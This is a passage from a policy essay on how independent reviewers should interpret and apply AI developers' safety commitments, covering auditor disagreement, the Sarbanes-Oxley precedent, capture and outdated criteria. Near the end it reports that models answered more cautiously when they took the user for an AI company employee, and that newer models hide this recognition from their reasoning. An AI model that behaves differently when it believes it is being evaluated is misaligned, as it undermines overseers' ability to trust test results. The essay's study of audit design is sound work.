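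For each of the five disputed items, each team should first write down, without consulting the other, how it read the requirement and which evidence decided the matter. The teams should not settle the items by voting or splitting the difference. Suppose the notes show that one team overlooked a log entry on one item. That item needs only a second look. On another, both teams saw that a document was two days late, but only one thought the delay mattered, so the requirement needs to state how much delay is acceptable. On the remaining three, the teams read a word differently, so those items need new wording or a ruling from whoever is responsible for the text.

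New teams should then test the new wording on new evidence, because the original teams have already discussed their differences. If the new teams agreed that 13 requirements were met and 5 were not, and disagreed on two, one in each direction, kappa would rise to about 0.76. Even a kappa of 1 would show only that the teams applied the criteria consistently, because they could also agree on a criterion that is far too lenient.

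### How American auditors started without a trial

American audits of internal financial controls show what can happen when auditors begin with an untested standard. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies to assess the controls that keep errors and fraud out of their accounts, and required their auditors to report on those controls. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board adopted a standard for these audits in March 2004, and larger companies had to comply for financial years ending from mid-November that year.

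Many companies and auditors found the standard too broad and too costly. Part of the problem was its definition of a "material weakness", the most serious kind of fault. The definition covered flaws that created "more than a remote likelihood" of a material error in the accounts. The board had meant the threshold to be what accountants call a reasonable possibility, but it later concluded that some auditors and companies had taken the phrase to include much less likely errors. This reading gave them reason to examine controls that hardly mattered.

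In 2007 the board replaced the standard and told auditors to start with the accounts, identify where a material error was most likely, and concentrate on the controls that would prevent it. The new standard also let them do less at smaller and simpler companies, and it changed "more than a remote likelihood" to "a reasonable possibility". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, issued matching guidance for managers.

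| Figure | Average cost per company |
|---|---|
| SEC forecast in 2003, excluding the auditor's fee | $91,000 a year |
| Survey by Financial Executives International, a professional association: first year | $4.36 million |
| Survey by the same association: 2006, still under the old standard | $2.9 million |
| SEC survey: the year before the 2007 changes | $2.87 million |
| SEC survey: the year after the 2007 changes | $2.33 million |

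The forecast and the association's figures are not directly comparable, because the association surveyed mainly large companies and included auditors' fees. The SEC's survey shows that costs fell by about 19% after the changes. But costs had already fallen by about a third under the old standard, as companies finished documenting their controls for the first time and auditors gained experience. The new wording probably explains only part of the later fall.

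The board's drafters knew what they meant by "more than a remote likelihood", and the misunderstanding became obvious only when other people used the phrase. "Substantially complied" in the Illinois act could be misunderstood in a similar way. Auditors and developers have all of 2027 to test how they apply it to old releases, and a few trials should take far less effort than a year of unnecessary work at every company.

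### While the review is under way

However carefully the two sides prepare, the evidence will raise questions they didn't expect. The reviewer should log each question as soon as it arises, recording the date, the clause, the readings each side proposes, how each reading would affect the verdict, and the decision. The log will then show if, for example, the developer first proposed a narrow meaning of "release" the day after the reviewer found that twenty customers had access to the model.

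Homewood and colleagues suggest a kick-off meeting to set expectations, one member of staff to coordinate with the reviewer, and an internal review beforehand. The internal review can supply the first entries in the log. The coordinator can help find documents but should not be the only person who explains what the rules mean. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". For example, if engineers say they have always treated early access as a release, that is good evidence of how the company understood its promise before the dispute.

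The developer should also be able to check the draft for factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct these without unduly influencing the conclusions. One way to do this is to send the developer the facts first, without the verdict, and ask for written corrections with evidence. For example, "The customers got access on 17 May, not 15 May" is a correction, but "The customers were only previewing the model" is partly an interpretation, so it belongs in the log.

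Each side also needs a named person to decide what the rules mean. The developer's representative would state the company's official interpretation, so that the reviewer doesn't get one answer from the engineers and another from the lawyers. The reviewer's representative would choose the interpretation used in the opinion and sign the opinion. Similarly, at accounting firms, one partner signs the audit of a listed company, and another experienced person who did not work on it examines the most important judgements. Naming a decision-maker keeps questions from staying unresolved until the report is due, though the decisions can still be wrong.

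### After the review

The developer should publish a reply to each finding. It could accept the finding, reject it with reasons, or promise to change the wording. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to answer their auditors' recommendations. A reply makes it harder to ignore a finding quietly, though the developer can still refuse to act. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

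If the two sides still disagree about the meaning, the report should print both readings side by side. In the invented case, it might look like this:

| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| "Release" means | Making the model available to the public | Giving anyone outside the company access, except to test it |
| Main reason | Companies distinguish previews from releases | A customer can misuse a model as easily as anyone else |
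| Date of release | 6 July | 15 May |
| Specialists finished | 29 May | 29 May |
| Result | Complied | Did not comply |

A regulator can see at once that the dispute is about one word, not the dates. The same layout would work for the disagreement between METR and Anthropic over what counts as doubling the pace of progress.

A developer could abuse this by inventing a second reading of every rule it broke. The reviewer should therefore report only readings that a careful person could have taken from the text before the event, and still say which one it prefers.

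Later reviewers need to be able to find and cite these decisions, or they will repeat the same arguments. International accounting has a committee for this purpose, the IFRS Interpretations Committee. Anyone can send it a question about how to apply a standard. The committee often concludes that the existing text gives an answer, and it publishes its reasoning after inviting comments on a draft. Companies that use the standards are expected to follow that reasoning.

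Frontier AI has no such committee. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. It could also publish decisions on what terms mean, with companies' secrets removed. These decisions would be most useful for terms in laws and common standards. Two developers' frameworks may use "release" to mean different things, so a ruling on one would not settle a dispute about the other.

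Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers end by listing the commitments that need further definition. The developer could then correct the wording before the framework's next release.

### Can agreement turn into capture?

Capture happens when a reviewer or regulator starts to serve the interests of the companies it is supposed to check. Regular discussions about what the rules mean give a developer many chances to win small concessions, each of which may look reasonable. Working alongside the developer's employees adds to the risk. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors among a company's staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

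Written independence rules such as AEF-1 only partly help. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 does not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. His invented example is an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, sets up an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity, and gets a lucrative job offer from his sister during the evaluation. He also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop evaluators' hope of future access from influencing their current findings. Funding is another concern. In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens and ran on credits that OpenAI paid for.

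The people who write the rules also move between institutions. Singer and colleagues disclose that one contributor to their report on California has since joined Anthropic, an adviser to the report has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the state's emergency office. With moves like these, a small group of people may end up on all sides of a discussion about what a single phrase means. This isn't evidence that anyone acted improperly, and the state needs people who understand the subject.

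Similar concerns apply to standards. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about how it develops AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Large companies can also afford to send more experts to standards committees. According to Broadband Breakfast, Bogen and her colleagues have warned of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competitors. A criterion requiring fifty full-time safety staff, for instance, might give the largest developers an advantage.

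A reviewer can adopt a lenient reading of a rule without ever discussing it with the developer, so keeping the two apart would not prevent lenient readings. Private agreement between them is the greater danger. If they publish their agreed readings before the review, critics can object while there is still time to change them. The two sides should not discuss the reviewer's verdict. A public authority should make the final decision on what terms mean when they could lead to a penalty, because it doesn't depend on the developer to invite it back.

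Publication does not fully address Bak-Coleman's point about future access. A reviewer who wants to be invited back may accept a weak definition and then apply it honestly. It would be safer if the people who settled the definitions were not competing to do the review.

### Precise criteria and box-ticking

A precise criterion can distract people from the purpose of a rule. New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools required audits for some kinds of bias but not for discrimination against disabled people. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, recalled being told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. An employer could therefore pass its audit while using a tool that unfairly rejected disabled applicants.

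The Center for Democracy and Technology has set out eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. It cites evidence that the New York law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It also warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important ways AI creates risk, or neglect the harms that most affect people. More precise wording would not help with either problem if the rules covered the wrong things.

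Homewood and colleagues' example list of controls has a similar weakness. To verify a promise to keep a safety argument accurate after release, the reviewer would check that the developer had appointed two people to monitor it, set up procedures for incidents and user complaints, reviewed threats every quarter, and held a meeting after each release. A developer could do all of this and still leave a false statement in the argument, so the reviewer needs to read the argument as well.

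Reviewing vague rules can become box-ticking too. It is better to combine each precise criterion, such as the 40 hours for each outside specialist, with a question about its purpose. Answering that question requires judgement, so the opinion should include the reasons for the answer.

Brundage and colleagues also want to protect audit criteria against gaming. A reviewer can publish what a rule means and still keep the details of the test secret. For example, a developer should know that early access counts as a release, but it doesn't need to know which customers' accounts the reviewer will inspect or exactly which attacks an evaluator will try.

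### Criteria that go out of date

Krywko reports that frontier systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. In one example, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed the identity of the supposed user. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when they took the user for an AI company employee. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this was no longer visible in newer models.

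Suppose a criterion required evaluators to search a model's reasoning for signs that the model knew who was testing it. The criterion might have worked for older models. Newer models could pass it even if they still changed their behaviour, because those signs had disappeared from their reasoning.

Laws and formal standards change slowly by comparison. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Parliament and the member states' governments then added a chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the act was published in July 2024, changed again in 2026 and will take full effect in 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strengthens standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes Commission proposals to speed up European standard-setting and give smaller companies more of a say.

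Some criteria go out of date faster than others. A definition of "release" could last for years, but a hacking test may be obsolete in months. The developer can therefore keep definitions and duties in the framework's main text, and put tests and scores in a dated annex that is easier to revise. It only has to say how it will replace a test that no longer works, not predict how the science will develop.

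Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. Criteria could work the same way. Suppose a rule requires a new risk assessment whenever an update adds five points to a model's score on a hacking test. Once the model scores 97 out of 100, no update can add five points, so none will trigger an assessment, however dangerous the model becomes. The rule should expire well before then, perhaps at a score of 85, and the developer should have a harder test ready.

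If an annex is easy to revise, a developer could weaken it by replacing a test shortly before testing a model that would fail it. To prevent this, the developer could publish each change before testing the model and, for the first release after a change, report results under both the old test and the new one. If the model fails only the old test, the reviewer can ask whether the new test is better or just easier to pass.
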